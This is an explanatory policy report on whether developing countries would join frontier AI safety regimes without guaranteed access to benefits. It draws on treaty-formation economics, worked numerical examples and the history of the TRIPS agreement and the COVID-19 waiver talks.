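# Would Global South states join frontier AI safety regimes without guaranteed access to benefits?

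## What joining a safety regime and guaranteed access mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies make them, mostly in the United States and China. Governments, the United Nations and some of those companies are discussing international rules to reduce severe risks from these models, such as large cyberattacks, help with building biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI systems. A safety regime is any such set of rules, standards or institutions, from a non-binding declaration to a treaty with limits and inspectors.

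The proposals come mainly from states and companies that already have the technology. Most states have no frontier developer, and many developing countries insist that safety rules must not shut them out. Whether they would join without guaranteed access matters because some regimes would fail without them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country. They also expect nearly all states to follow once Washington and Beijing lead, though they offer little support for this beyond the influence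 of those two governments.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is less concerned about how many states join. Frontier training needs huge, visible data centres, and many steps of the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, so Belfield thinks international rules can focus on five to ten companies. On that view, a regime could start before most states sign, though how much it needs them depends on what it requires states to do.

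The Global South is a political label for the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It corresponds roughly to the Group of 77, a UN negotiating group of more than 130 members. China often speaks alongside the group, but it has frontier developers and so would be providing access rather than seeking it. The rest have no common AI policy, and their AI capacity varies widely. India and the United Arab Emirates train their own models, below the frontier. Malaysia hosts large data centres, many of them for foreign companies. Barbados, like most of the group, uses AI that others built. Many of these countries are also new to AI diplomacy. Of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, 111 had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

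### A ladder of regimes

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, an institution that enforces them, and technical means of checking compliance. Regimes differ in how much of this they contain. They range from declarations, to shared testing and incident reporting, to limits on training or capability, and finally to control of chips and model weights.

A declaration contains only rules, and they are weak. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that called for secure and trustworthy AI. It contained no concrete commitments to regulate, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. A government without a frontier developer has to do almost nothing to join such a declaration except agree on the wording.

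Shared testing requires more of a state. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests it might include a common evaluation framework, shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and minimum transparency. A state that only uses AI would need people who can test imported models in local languages, an office that receives and passes on incident reports, and a team that responds to incidents. Many states have none of these. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Shared testing is therefore expensive for these governments relative to their resources. If somebody else pays, it is close to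 a benefit, because the state learns whether the products it already buys are safe.

Safety regimes limit training by limiting compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI. Regulators measure a training run by the arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so a FLOP threshold works as a first filter for risky models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposals for international agreements start oversight at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, generally lower than domestic rules do. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and the Biden administration's executive order used 10²⁶.

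If a state trains no AI models, accepting a cap on training compute means promising not to do something it already cannot do. It would pass a law against larger training runs and stop foreign companies from renting local data centres to get round the limit. For a state that builds models, the effect depends on the level of the cap. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words). The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the Emirates could not lawfully train it again under this ban. A cap at 10²⁶ would allow them about 25 times as much compute as Falcon 180B used.

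Chip controls would affect even countries that train no AI models. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a well-funded university department could reach the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which every chip owner and data centre operator would tell a central regulator what they have and where, with an update at each sale. In Malaysia, that would mean officials and perhaps foreign inspectors inside private data centres, plus checks on re-export, while Barbados might need little more than a customs rule.

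Belfield proposes using chip controls to give states a reason to join. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, loosely modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state could import state-of-the-art chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic AI regulation. Joining would give a state permission to import the chips, but the state would still have to pay for them, so one without the money for a data centre would be no closer to having one.

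Model weights are a model's trained parameters. Controlling them starts with protecting them from theft, which is mostly the companies' burden. A stricter rule could also stop developers from publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. States that only use AI would probably be affected most, since a downloaded copy is the one form of access that a supplier cannot easily take back.

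### Endorsing, signing, ratifying, carrying out

A country reported to have joined an AI initiative may have endorsed it, signed it or ratified it. Endorsement is a political act with no legal effect. The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched by Norway and Finland, had been endorsed by 32 states by 20 November 2026, though these endorsements are commonly called signatures. Signing a treaty is a legal act that signals an intention to join. It obliges the state not to undermine the treaty's purpose, but not yet to carry out its terms. Ratification creates that further obligation and usually requires a vote in parliament. This process can take a long time. Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in 2025 but cannot sign it until they finish an annex.

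Implementing a commitment is a separate step from endorsing or ratifying it. A government has to write the law, hire the inspectors and keep paying them. For testing and incident reporting, implementation is nearly all that matters, and a poor state can endorse a commitment in good faith and then do nothing because it lacks staff. Ratifying a training cap without implementing it may be worse than not joining, since other parties would rely on a restraint that did not exist.

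Even endorsement has been rare outside rich countries. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes global AI governance as overwhelmingly non-binding and cites a 2024 UN count of membership in the seven most important initiatives. Only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all of them, and a hundred other states belonged to none. New Delhi has since broadened participation, but only through endorsement, the least demanding step.

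### What counts as access

Benefit sharing means passing on the gains from a technology to states that did not develop it. The benefits discussed in the AI debate fall into four groups, and governments do not always mean the same group when they use the term.

The most obvious benefit is access to products, meaning the use of good AI models at a price a poor country can afford. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, partly modeled on bulk purchasing of vaccines, that would develop or acquire AI systems and distribute them to underserved countries.

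Compute lets a country run models on its own terms, and perhaps train small ones. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors.

Everything else depends on money and skills. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) calls for joint research funding and mentorship for new policymakers.

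The last benefit is a say in the rules. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China in July 2026, a representative of Uruguay described the coming divide as one of "access to the capacity to shape technology". Schoemaker (2026) quotes this with approval in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would instead begin with an Executive Council of two members, the United States and China, which could expand later.

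These benefits cannot fully replace one another. Schoemaker warns that states with nothing to trade get compute and standards on terms they cannot set, and calls the result "dependency with better access". Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants sales to include the buyer's right to cut off a supplier's models in an emergency. A government could get cheap models without that right.

Promises also differ in strength. A stated aim creates no obligation. A best-effort clause obliges a party only to try, so a breach is hard to prove. A binding contract specifies what will be provided, how much, by when, and what happens if it isn't. The table uses invented wordings to illustrate these differences.

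| Benefit | Aim | Best effort | Binding contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | "We recognise the value of affordable access." | Parties will encourage developers to lower prices. | A named company supplies a named model at a fixed price for five years and pays damages if it stops. |
| Compute | "We support wider access to computing power." | Parties will try to offer spare capacity to regional pools. | Each pool receives a stated number of processor-hours every quarter. |
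| Money and skills | "We invite donors to contribute." | Parties will seek to fill a fund by a target date. | Parties owe fixed contributions, as they owe UN dues. |
| A say in the rules | "We welcome inclusive dialogue." | Parties will consult developing countries before they change a threshold. | The treaty text fixes seats and votes. |

An access guarantee is the last kind of promise, one that is binding and specific enough to enforce. Governments conclude treaties, but private companies own the frontier models, and Chesterman points out that a small number of them decide what to build and when to release it. A state can therefore make a binding promise of access to models it does not control. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect separate bodies to handle standards, security and benefit sharing. That division may be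 sensible, but it would also leave negotiators in a safety body with no benefits to offer.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding regime for frontier AI exists. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU's AI Act binds companies that sell in Europe. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that the EU has put off the Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, and describes the American position as voluntary and adoption-first. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other founding members set up in Shanghai in July 2026, makes no rules.

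The newest proposal came on 23 November 2026, at the end of the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, which also produced the idea of processor pools. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to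 set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Gill said before the summit that the framework is neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries would use it to build their own safety infrastructure. That puts it at the level of shared testing and incident reporting, which commit a state to much less than a training cap would. An AFP report in the Express Tribune called international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete. The work is supposed to take a year, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to continue it.

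On access, the call promises support but does not specify the amount or the source. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which Schoemaker puts at three billion dollars, and a UN-backed network already has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The summit's closing Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The centres, which supply skills, are the most tangible of these measures. The fund, the processor pools and the new investment are still aims.

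## How a government weighs joining

Whether a government needs an access guarantee before it joins a safety regime depends on what else joining would bring. Scott Barrett developed an economic theory of such decisions for environmental treaties, in papers from the 1990s and later in the books *Environment and Statecraft* and *Why Cooperate?*. Because states are sovereign, no court or police force can make them join a treaty, and members can usually leave after giving notice. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving or breaking the rules.

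### Free riding

The main obstacle is free riding, in which a country enjoys the safety that others' restraint produces without accepting restraint itself. *The economics of international agreements*, which Barrett wrote for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives an example of ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each can cut its pollution at its own expense, and every cut benefits all ten. Without a treaty, each country earns 3,800 units. If three sign a treaty and choose the cuts that are best for them jointly, each member earns 4,600. The seven outsiders earn 6,200 each, because they enjoy the cleaner environment but each cut only a third as much as a member does. A fourth member would earn 5,600, less than the 6,200 it gets by staying out, so membership stops at three. The ten countries then earn 57,200 in total, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

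The three stay together because if one leaves, the other two cut less, and the leaver loses as much from that as it saves by leaving. In a large group, one departure hardly affects the rest, so their reaction is too weak to deter anyone.

A harsher punishment might keep more countries cooperating. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) tests this with a simple model in which z countries cooperate. Each of them earns −c + dz, and every other country earns bz. Here c is the cost of cooperating, and each cooperating country adds d to the earnings of every cooperator and b to those of every other country. After a breach, the other members stop cooperating until the offender has made amends by cooperating alone, and each of them earns b while it does so. If they forgave the offender at once, each would earn −c + dN, where N is the number of countries. They will carry out the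 threat only if b is at least that large, so full cooperation can last only if N is no larger than (b + c)/d.

When b = d = 3 and c = 4, a self-enforcing treaty can hold at most two countries. When b = d = 1 and c = 149, it can hold up to 150. Full cooperation among 150 countries would bring each of them 446 units in the first case, where it cannot last, but only 1 unit in the second. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can hold nearly every country only when the gains from cooperation are small.

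Real treaties often exceed this limit. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, derives the same limit of three members from a standard model and says that it does not fit some of the large coalitions that exist. The countries in Barrett's model are also identical, whereas in frontier AI a few states have nearly all the capability and the rest have almost nothing to restrain. The theory has to explain why those other states would bother to join.

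### The rule

The comparison that a single government faces fits on one line. This version condenses the theory and adds terms for standing and for broken promises; Barrett did not write it in this form. A state joins if

dP·L + R + X + q·A > C

where

- dP is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe that this state's own joining causes
- L is what the state would lose in a catastrophe
- R is the standing and voice that membership brings
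- X is the penalty for staying out, such as losing the right to import advanced chips
- A is the value of the access that members are promised
- q is the chance that whoever made the promise keeps it
- C is the cost of joining, including laws, inspectors, lost business and forgone AI development.

Only benefits that depend on membership belong in A. If a country can download a good open-weight model or buy one from a Chinese company that the regime does not cover, the model promised to members is worth only its advantage over those alternatives.

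### Why safety alone rarely decides

The product dP·L is the only part of the rule that concerns safety, and for most states it is close to zero. Barbados may believe that an AI disaster would ruin it, and may badly want a regime to exist. But the risk depends on whether the United States and China restrain their developers, not on whether Barbados signs. Suppose a state would lose 10,000 units in a catastrophe and 40 by joining. Joining for safety alone is worthwhile only if that one signature cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.4 percentage points. A country that trains no models seems unlikely to have that much effect.

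A very large L weakens this argument. If the loss is a million units, a cut of 0.004 percentage points is enough, and someone who thinks human extinction is at stake could say that every signature is worthwhile. But the size of L matters only if dP is above zero, and dP may be exactly zero when a law forbids something that nobody in the country can do.

Climate negotiations have a similar problem because they include every UN member, even those with tiny emissions. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters would help; frontier AI is more concentrated than emissions are.

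Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes each state's contribution look even smaller. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which players pay into a common effort to avoid crossing a threshold that brings heavy losses for all. Groups that know where the threshold is can coordinate to avoid crossing it. When its location is uncertain, coordination collapses, though players still cooperate more than with no threshold. A likely reason is that a known threshold lets each player see when their own payment is decisive. Nobody knows at what capability level frontier AI becomes catastrophic, so few governments could show that their own restraint would be decisive.

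Some states do matter individually. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett separates problems that depend on everyone's combined effort from "weakest-link" problems, which depend on the states that contribute least. A training cap is partly a weakest-link problem, because one country where companies can train without limit might undo the restraint of all the others. Only countries that could host such training pose this risk, but their number can grow quickly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a compute limit signed by China and the NATO states, and worries about an outsider that obtains enough chips to train at the limit. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A state with money, electricity and a willing chip supplier could therefore go from irrelevant to pivotal within a year. The Emirates could plausibly do this, and perhaps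 Malaysia could too.

Negotiators can also design a treaty to raise dP. Many treaties enter into force only after a set number of states ratify them. If that number includes every state whose restraint matters, each of them knows that refusing would keep the treaty from taking effect. But this works only if the other states would abandon the treaty, and Barrett finds that this threat is often not credible. Most treaties end up with more members than the minimum, so he suspects that the clause usually helps states coordinate and does little to stop free riding.

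### Three invented states

The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The first state uses AI that others built. The second hosts large data centres for foreign companies. The third has developers of its own, and joining would mean giving up much of their work.

| State and regime | dP·L | R | X | A | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI user, declaration | 0 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 1 | Joins without access |
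| AI user, binding limit | 0 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 40 | Joins only if q exceeds 0.35 |
| Data-centre host, binding limit | 0 | 10 | 300 | 200 | 250 | Joins without access |
| Developer, not pivotal | 0 | 20 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | Stays out even at q = 1 |
| Developer, pivotal | 600 | 20 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | Joins if q exceeds 0.76 |

The AI user signs a declaration for the sake of standing, because it gives up almost nothing by signing. A binding limit would make it give up more than standing is worth, so whether it accepts one depends on the access it gets in return. But its signature adds almost nothing to safety, so the regime's members have little safety reason to offer access worth 100. They would need another reason, such as its vote at the UN.

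The host joins because of the penalty, X. Without X, joining would bring it only 210 against a cost of 250, even if access were guaranteed. With X, joining brings 310 without any promise of access. But the host also has to believe the threat. If it thinks members might never cut off its chips, it should multiply X by the probability that they would. That probability has to exceed 0.8 if no access is on offer, but only about 0.47 if access is offered at q = 0.5, so access can make up for a doubtful threat.

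Threats are often doubtful because carrying them out also hurts the states that made them, as Barrett (1999) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. Chip exporters, for example, would lose a customer. Barrett thinks the trade sanctions in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, were credible mainly because production would otherwise have moved to countries outside it. A chip cut-off could be credible against a data-centre host for the same reason, since frontier training might otherwise move there, but this would not apply to a state that only uses AI. Penalties also grow with membership, because each chip-producing state that joins leaves outsiders with fewer sellers. Joining can therefore go from unattractive to unavoidable as membership grows.

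Barrett adds that members may fairly penalise free riders, but a state can stay out simply because it has little interest in the problem. In that case, compensating it for the cost of complying helps make the threat of sanctions fair. So a regime that threatened to cut off a poor AI user would probably have to offer it access as well.

The developer gives up something worth far more than the access it is offered for joining. No promise of access is enough to make joining worthwhile unless the developer's own restraint matters, either because its rivals would otherwise race ahead or because it could build a dangerous model itself. In those cases, the added safety makes up for more than half of what it gives up, and a credible promise can make up for the rest.

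### What a promise is worth

The states that might need access most have to decide how far to trust promises of it. Kapstein's *Side Payments in World Politics* (2025) examines when one state can credibly promise to pay another for its cooperation. Recipients discount these promises because nobody can enforce them, and experience gives them reason to. Rich countries have paid developing countries billions less in climate finance than they committed, according to Princeton SPIA's research summary, *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results*. Kapstein finds that both sides are more likely to keep to a deal when the payments are a small political or economic burden. He also expects payments to be small and steady, since members may need a continuing reason to stay.

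A state may therefore accept a smaller promise and reject a larger one if it thinks the smaller one is more likely to be kept. If donors offer the AI user access worth 100 but it sees a 30 per cent chance that they will deliver, it values the offer at 30. Adding 5 for standing brings the total to 35, below its cost of 40, so it doesn't join. If they offer access worth 50 and it sees an 80 per cent chance of delivery, it values the offer at 40. With the same 5 for standing, the total is 45, and it joins.

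Free riding also affects the donors. Barrett (1999) argues that compensating payments have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain, because each rich country would prefer that another one paid. Frontier AI has fewer potential donors than climate policy, so they might agree more easily on how much each should pay. But companies own the models, which lowers q even if the donors agree.

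The timing of obligations and access matters as much as the donors' honesty. A state that must pass laws and admit inspectors years before it receives access loses everything it has spent if the donors break their promise. If access comes in yearly instalments, the state can withdraw when they stop and lose only a year's spending. This protects the AI user, whose costs are mostly salaries, but does little for the developer, which cannot reassemble a research team it disbanded five years earlier.

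Some evidence suggests that promises of assistance affect whether governments join treaties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, found that treaties with assistance provisions attract substantially more participants, and that monitoring and enforcement provisions do not seem to keep countries away. The finding is about ratification, so it cannot show whether governments received the assistance.

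### Holding out

A state that would gain from joining may still wait. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, and then enforce the one they chose. Expecting a long relationship makes enforcement easier, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. It also makes bargaining harder, because states have more reason to hold out for better terms when those terms will last for decades.

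A state gains by waiting if s·G > D, where s is the chance that waiting brings a better deal, G is the extra value of that deal, and D is the loss from delay. Suppose a regime offers the AI user a ten-year binding limit with access at q = 0.5. Joining is worth 5 + 50 − 40 = 15, so the state would gain by signing today. Its diplomats see a 40 per cent chance that another year of talks would turn the promise into a contract with q = 0.9, which would add 40 units. The delay would lose the state 6 units through reduced standing and a slower start. Since 0.4 × 40 = 16 is greater than 6, the state waits. It would sign at once if the chance of a contract were below 15 per cent.

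It would also sign at once if the agreement lasted three years. The better terms would then be worth about 12, and 0.4 × 12 is 4.8, which is less than 6. Frontier AI changes so fast that negotiators may prefer short agreements, which would weaken the motive to hold out. However, a three-year promise of access is worth less than a longer one to a country that wants to build on it.

The prospect of transfers can itself delay agreement. Harstad notes that countries hoping for transfers may bargain harder or appoint negotiators who are reluctant to cooperate. A clause that gives early joiners every later improvement in the terms would remove the advantage of waiting, but it would also reduce the pressure to improve them, because the states that wanted better terms would already have signed.

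Most states cannot change s much on their own. If a regime can do without Barbados, for example, it will not rewrite its terms to get Barbados to sign. Holding out makes more sense for a state that hosts data centres, or for small states that hold out together.

### Politics and fairness

The rule treats a state as a single decision-maker. In practice, the foreign ministry may gain the standing while other ministries and local companies bear the costs. Harstad builds on the idea of a two-level game, in which a negotiator has to satisfy foreign governments and then the people at home who ratify the agreement. If the AI user's parliament puts the cost of the binding limit at 60 and its negotiator puts it at 40, the promise of access needs a credibility of 0.55, not 0.35. Spilker and Koubi found this kind of obstacle in data on 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000.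 Governments ratified less often when their constitutions required a legislative supermajority, and they also ratified "hard" treaties less often. The second result seems to conflict with that of Bernauer and colleagues, whose team included both Spilker and Koubi, so how far strict terms deter states remains unsettled.

Pressure from allies is easier to include, as part of X. Finke expects signatories to press other states to join. But if the US and China backed different regimes, a country that buys weapons from one and telecoms equipment from the other could face a penalty whichever it chose. X would then be the difference between the two penalties, which could be negative.

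A bigger challenge to the rule is the rival view that governments reject unfair offers even when accepting would leave them better off. The evidence for this view comes largely from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the second player either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. A purely self-interested second player would accept any offer above zero. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 per cent.

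UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All* reports that policy and business elites rejected low offers in the game more often than students and online participants did. David Victor and colleagues ran it with former members of the US House of Representatives, senior officials, corporate strategists and policy experts, and those with the most experience rejected low offers most often. Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, likewise argue that whether people accept an outcome, or suffer losses to resist it, often depends as much on whether it looks fair as on what they get.

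These experiments do not show that a state would turn down a deal it needs. Participants in the San Diego study came largely from American institutions, and each decided alone about a laboratory prize. Attitudes to fairness also differ from person to person. *Fair is Fair* (2015) applies this point to diplomacy, combining a bargaining experiment with archival research on French, British and German relations between the wars. So a government's concern for fairness may depend on who holds office.

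The rule can include this by subtracting F, the amount a government would give up to avoid terms it considers unfair, from the gain from joining. The data-centre host gains 60 by joining, so it would refuse only if F were above 60. The AI user gains 15 when q is 0.5, so an F of 20 would be enough to make it refuse. The rival view is therefore most persuasive in close cases. Under that view, access is also worth more than its market price, because a decent offer would both add to A and reduce F.

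While talks continue, a state holding out for better terms looks the same as one refusing on principle. The difference appears at the final offer, which the first state signs and the second rejects despite the loss. Victor says scholars have tended to dismiss complaints about fairness in climate negotiations as empty talk. The experiments suggest that some of those complaints are sincere, but a government that only wants better terms has every reason to make the same ones.

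## The fight over the TRIPS waiver

Poorer states that joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted rules about technology that richer states owned. The WTO's Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) obliges members to protect patents, copyright, trade secrets and similar rights to a common minimum standard, which for patents is 20 years from the date of application. If a member falls short, another member can bring a complaint and eventually retaliate against its exports. A state cannot join the WTO without accepting TRIPS.

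TRIPS protects the owners of technology, so its purpose differs from that of a safety regime. But the governments that accepted it faced a similar choice. They could take on a costly rule in return for promises of uncertain value, or stay out and face a penalty. In 2020 many of them wanted relief from the rule, which tested how much influence membership had given them.

### Why developing countries accepted TRIPS

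Before TRIPS, each country largely chose what to patent. When the negotiations started, more than 50 countries granted no patents on medicines, Carlos Correa recalls in the South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025). Correa led the commission that instructed Argentina's negotiators and now heads the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. India had almost abolished patents on medicines in 1970 and had since built a large industry making generic copies.

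Developing countries had tried to loosen the Paris Convention, the main patent treaty, and to agree an international code on technology transfer, but both efforts failed. The United States meanwhile took intellectual property to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, because countries there could retaliate against a member that broke the rules. It became part of the Uruguay Round of trade talks, launched in 1986. For more than two years, developing countries insisted that they had agreed to discuss only counterfeit goods.

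Correa gives two reasons why developing countries gave way. At a meeting in Montreal, rich countries told them to expect no concessions on farm goods and textiles without a deal on intellectual property. The United States was also using Section 301 of its trade law to threaten or punish individual countries, including Brazil, and governments hoped that a common system for settling disputes would end this. The system only partly did so. Jayashree Watal, who negotiated for India, notes that India has been on the US "Special 301" list of countries with weak intellectual property protection every year since 1989.

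The final push came in 1991, when Washington and Brussels agreed on what they called "the power play", as Steinberg (2009) describes in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*. They would withdraw from the GATT of 1947, sign a nearly identical new one, and extend its trade terms only to countries that accepted all the WTO agreements. A country that refused TRIPS would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. In the rule for joining set out earlier, this makes X very large. A country that exported textiles could gain by signing even if its government considered TRIPS harmful.

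Developing countries largely failed to stand together. In Watal (2025), *WTO TRIPS Agreement*, the Indian negotiator describes trying in late 1990 to protect compulsory licensing, in which a government lets someone make a patented product without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. An alliance of Commonwealth countries with similar laws quickly collapsed under American pressure, and governments in Southeast Asia and Latin America were wary of angering Washington. India then proposed one set of conditions for both compulsory licences and governments' own use of patents. The EU, Canada and Japan supported this, which isolated the United States in its attempt to restrict the grounds for a licence. TRIPS also leaves "invention" undefined, and India later used that gap to refuse patents on minor changes to existing drugs.

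Watal concludes that India could live with the TRIPS agreement, whereas Correa thinks coercion explains it better than negotiation does. Both took part in the talks, and their accounts agree on most of the facts. They may differ partly because of what their countries could do afterwards, since India had an industry able to exploit the gaps in the text.

### The promise of technology

TRIPS gave the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states, long transition periods that still apply. Under Article 66.2, developed members also "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to encourage technology transfer to least developed members.

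For *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, Moon (2008) read all 56 reports that governments filed on their Article 66.2 duty between 1999 and 2007. The reports listed 292 programmes, of which 90 specifically targeted least developed WTO members. Only 64 of those, or 22 per cent of the total, encouraged technology transfer, even under a definition that included scholarships and sending skilled volunteers. Spain reported a patent database for Latin American countries, none of them least developed. Ireland reported that it was not involved in technology transfer at all. Only Sweden explicitly tied a programme to Article 66.2.

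The study could not measure how much technology moved, and governments describing their own compliance probably overstate it. Three years later, Moon (2011), in *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs*, again found little evidence of incentives beyond business as usual. In a WTO (2018) document, the least developed members complained that many of the programmes reported to them had recipients in other countries. Together with the African, Caribbean and Pacific groups, they now ask only that members consider a voluntary list of example incentives. The WTO's General Council discussed the request in December 2025 but made no decision, according to the South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026).

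The trade half of the bargain went better. The Uruguay Round set a ten-year schedule for ending rich countries' quotas on textile imports. Importers kept most of the quotas until the last day, but the quotas did end on 1 January 2005. Article 66.2 was just as legally binding, but it set no amounts or deadline and did not define technology transfer, so a breach was almost impossible to prove.

### Doha and a single customer

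The next fight was over HIV medicines. In 2001, at a ministerial meeting in Doha, African governments led a coalition of developing countries that stayed united and won a Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health. The declaration confirmed that members may issue compulsory licences and choose the grounds for them. Watal, who by then worked for the WTO's secretariat, calls the declaration a victory that restated a balance already in the agreement.

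The declaration did not resolve a problem created by Article 31(f) of TRIPS, which requires production under a compulsory licence to serve mainly the domestic market. A country without drug factories could issue a licence, but a foreign manufacturer producing under a compulsory licence could not make most of its output for that country. In August 2003, WTO members agreed a system for exporting under licence, which they later wrote into TRIPS as Article 31bis.

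Rwanda was the first country to import drugs this way. In July 2007 it told the WTO that it planned to import an HIV drug, TriAvir, from the Canadian company Apotex, and about two months later Canada issued a licence covering nine patented inventions (Hestermeyer 2007, *Canadian-made Drugs for Rwanda*). The first pills left Canada in September 2008, 14 months after the notice. *Revisiting the TRIPS Regime* (Amollo 2009) puts the planned shipment at seven million pills for 21,000 patients. A second shipment followed in 2009.

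No other country has completed an import under the system. *A one-time-only combination* (2013) lists the EU, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway, India, China and South Korea among those that had passed laws to allow exports under it. The South Centre calls the system practically unused and blames its burdensome requirements. An importing country can't use the right alone, because it needs a willing manufacturer abroad and a foreign government prepared to license that manufacturer.

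### Twenty months of negotiation

India and South Africa proposed the waiver on 2 October 2020, two months before the first large vaccination campaigns began. Munoz Tellez (2020) reproduces the text. The waiver would have freed WTO members from applying or enforcing four sections of TRIPS, covering copyright, industrial designs, patents and undisclosed information such as trade secrets, for anything used to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19. The sponsors left the number of years blank but wanted the waiver to last until vaccination was widespread and most people were immune. They argued that many governments found the existing flexibilities hard to use, that patents were not the only barrier, and that the export system was slow and cumbersome.

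Kenya and Eswatini joined within two weeks. The proposal eventually had 65 sponsors and the support of more than 100 of the WTO's 164 members, according to the South Centre's *TRIPS Waiver* (2022). WTO rules allow three-quarters of the members to adopt a waiver by vote, but in practice members decide by consensus, so a few determined opponents were enough to stop it.

The EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland were the most prominent opponents of the waiver. In October 2020 the EU told the TRIPS Council, which oversees the agreement, that there was "no indication" that intellectual property had been a genuine barrier. The statement appears in *WTO TRIPS Council (October 2020)* (2020), published by Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigns for access to medicines. The UK government's *UK statement to the TRIPS Council* argued that intellectual property rights provide the incentive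 to create vaccines. Switzerland, home to Roche and Novartis, took a similar position.

The United States changed sides on 5 May 2021. In her *Statement from Ambassador Katherine Tai on the Covid-19 Trips Waiver* (2021), the Biden administration's trade representative supported waiving protection for vaccines, did not mention tests or treatments, and warned that the talks would take time. Later that month the sponsors revised their proposal to name the products it covered and set a minimum duration of three years, but kept all four kinds of right. By December 2021 Britain was still reporting no consensus on a broad waiver.

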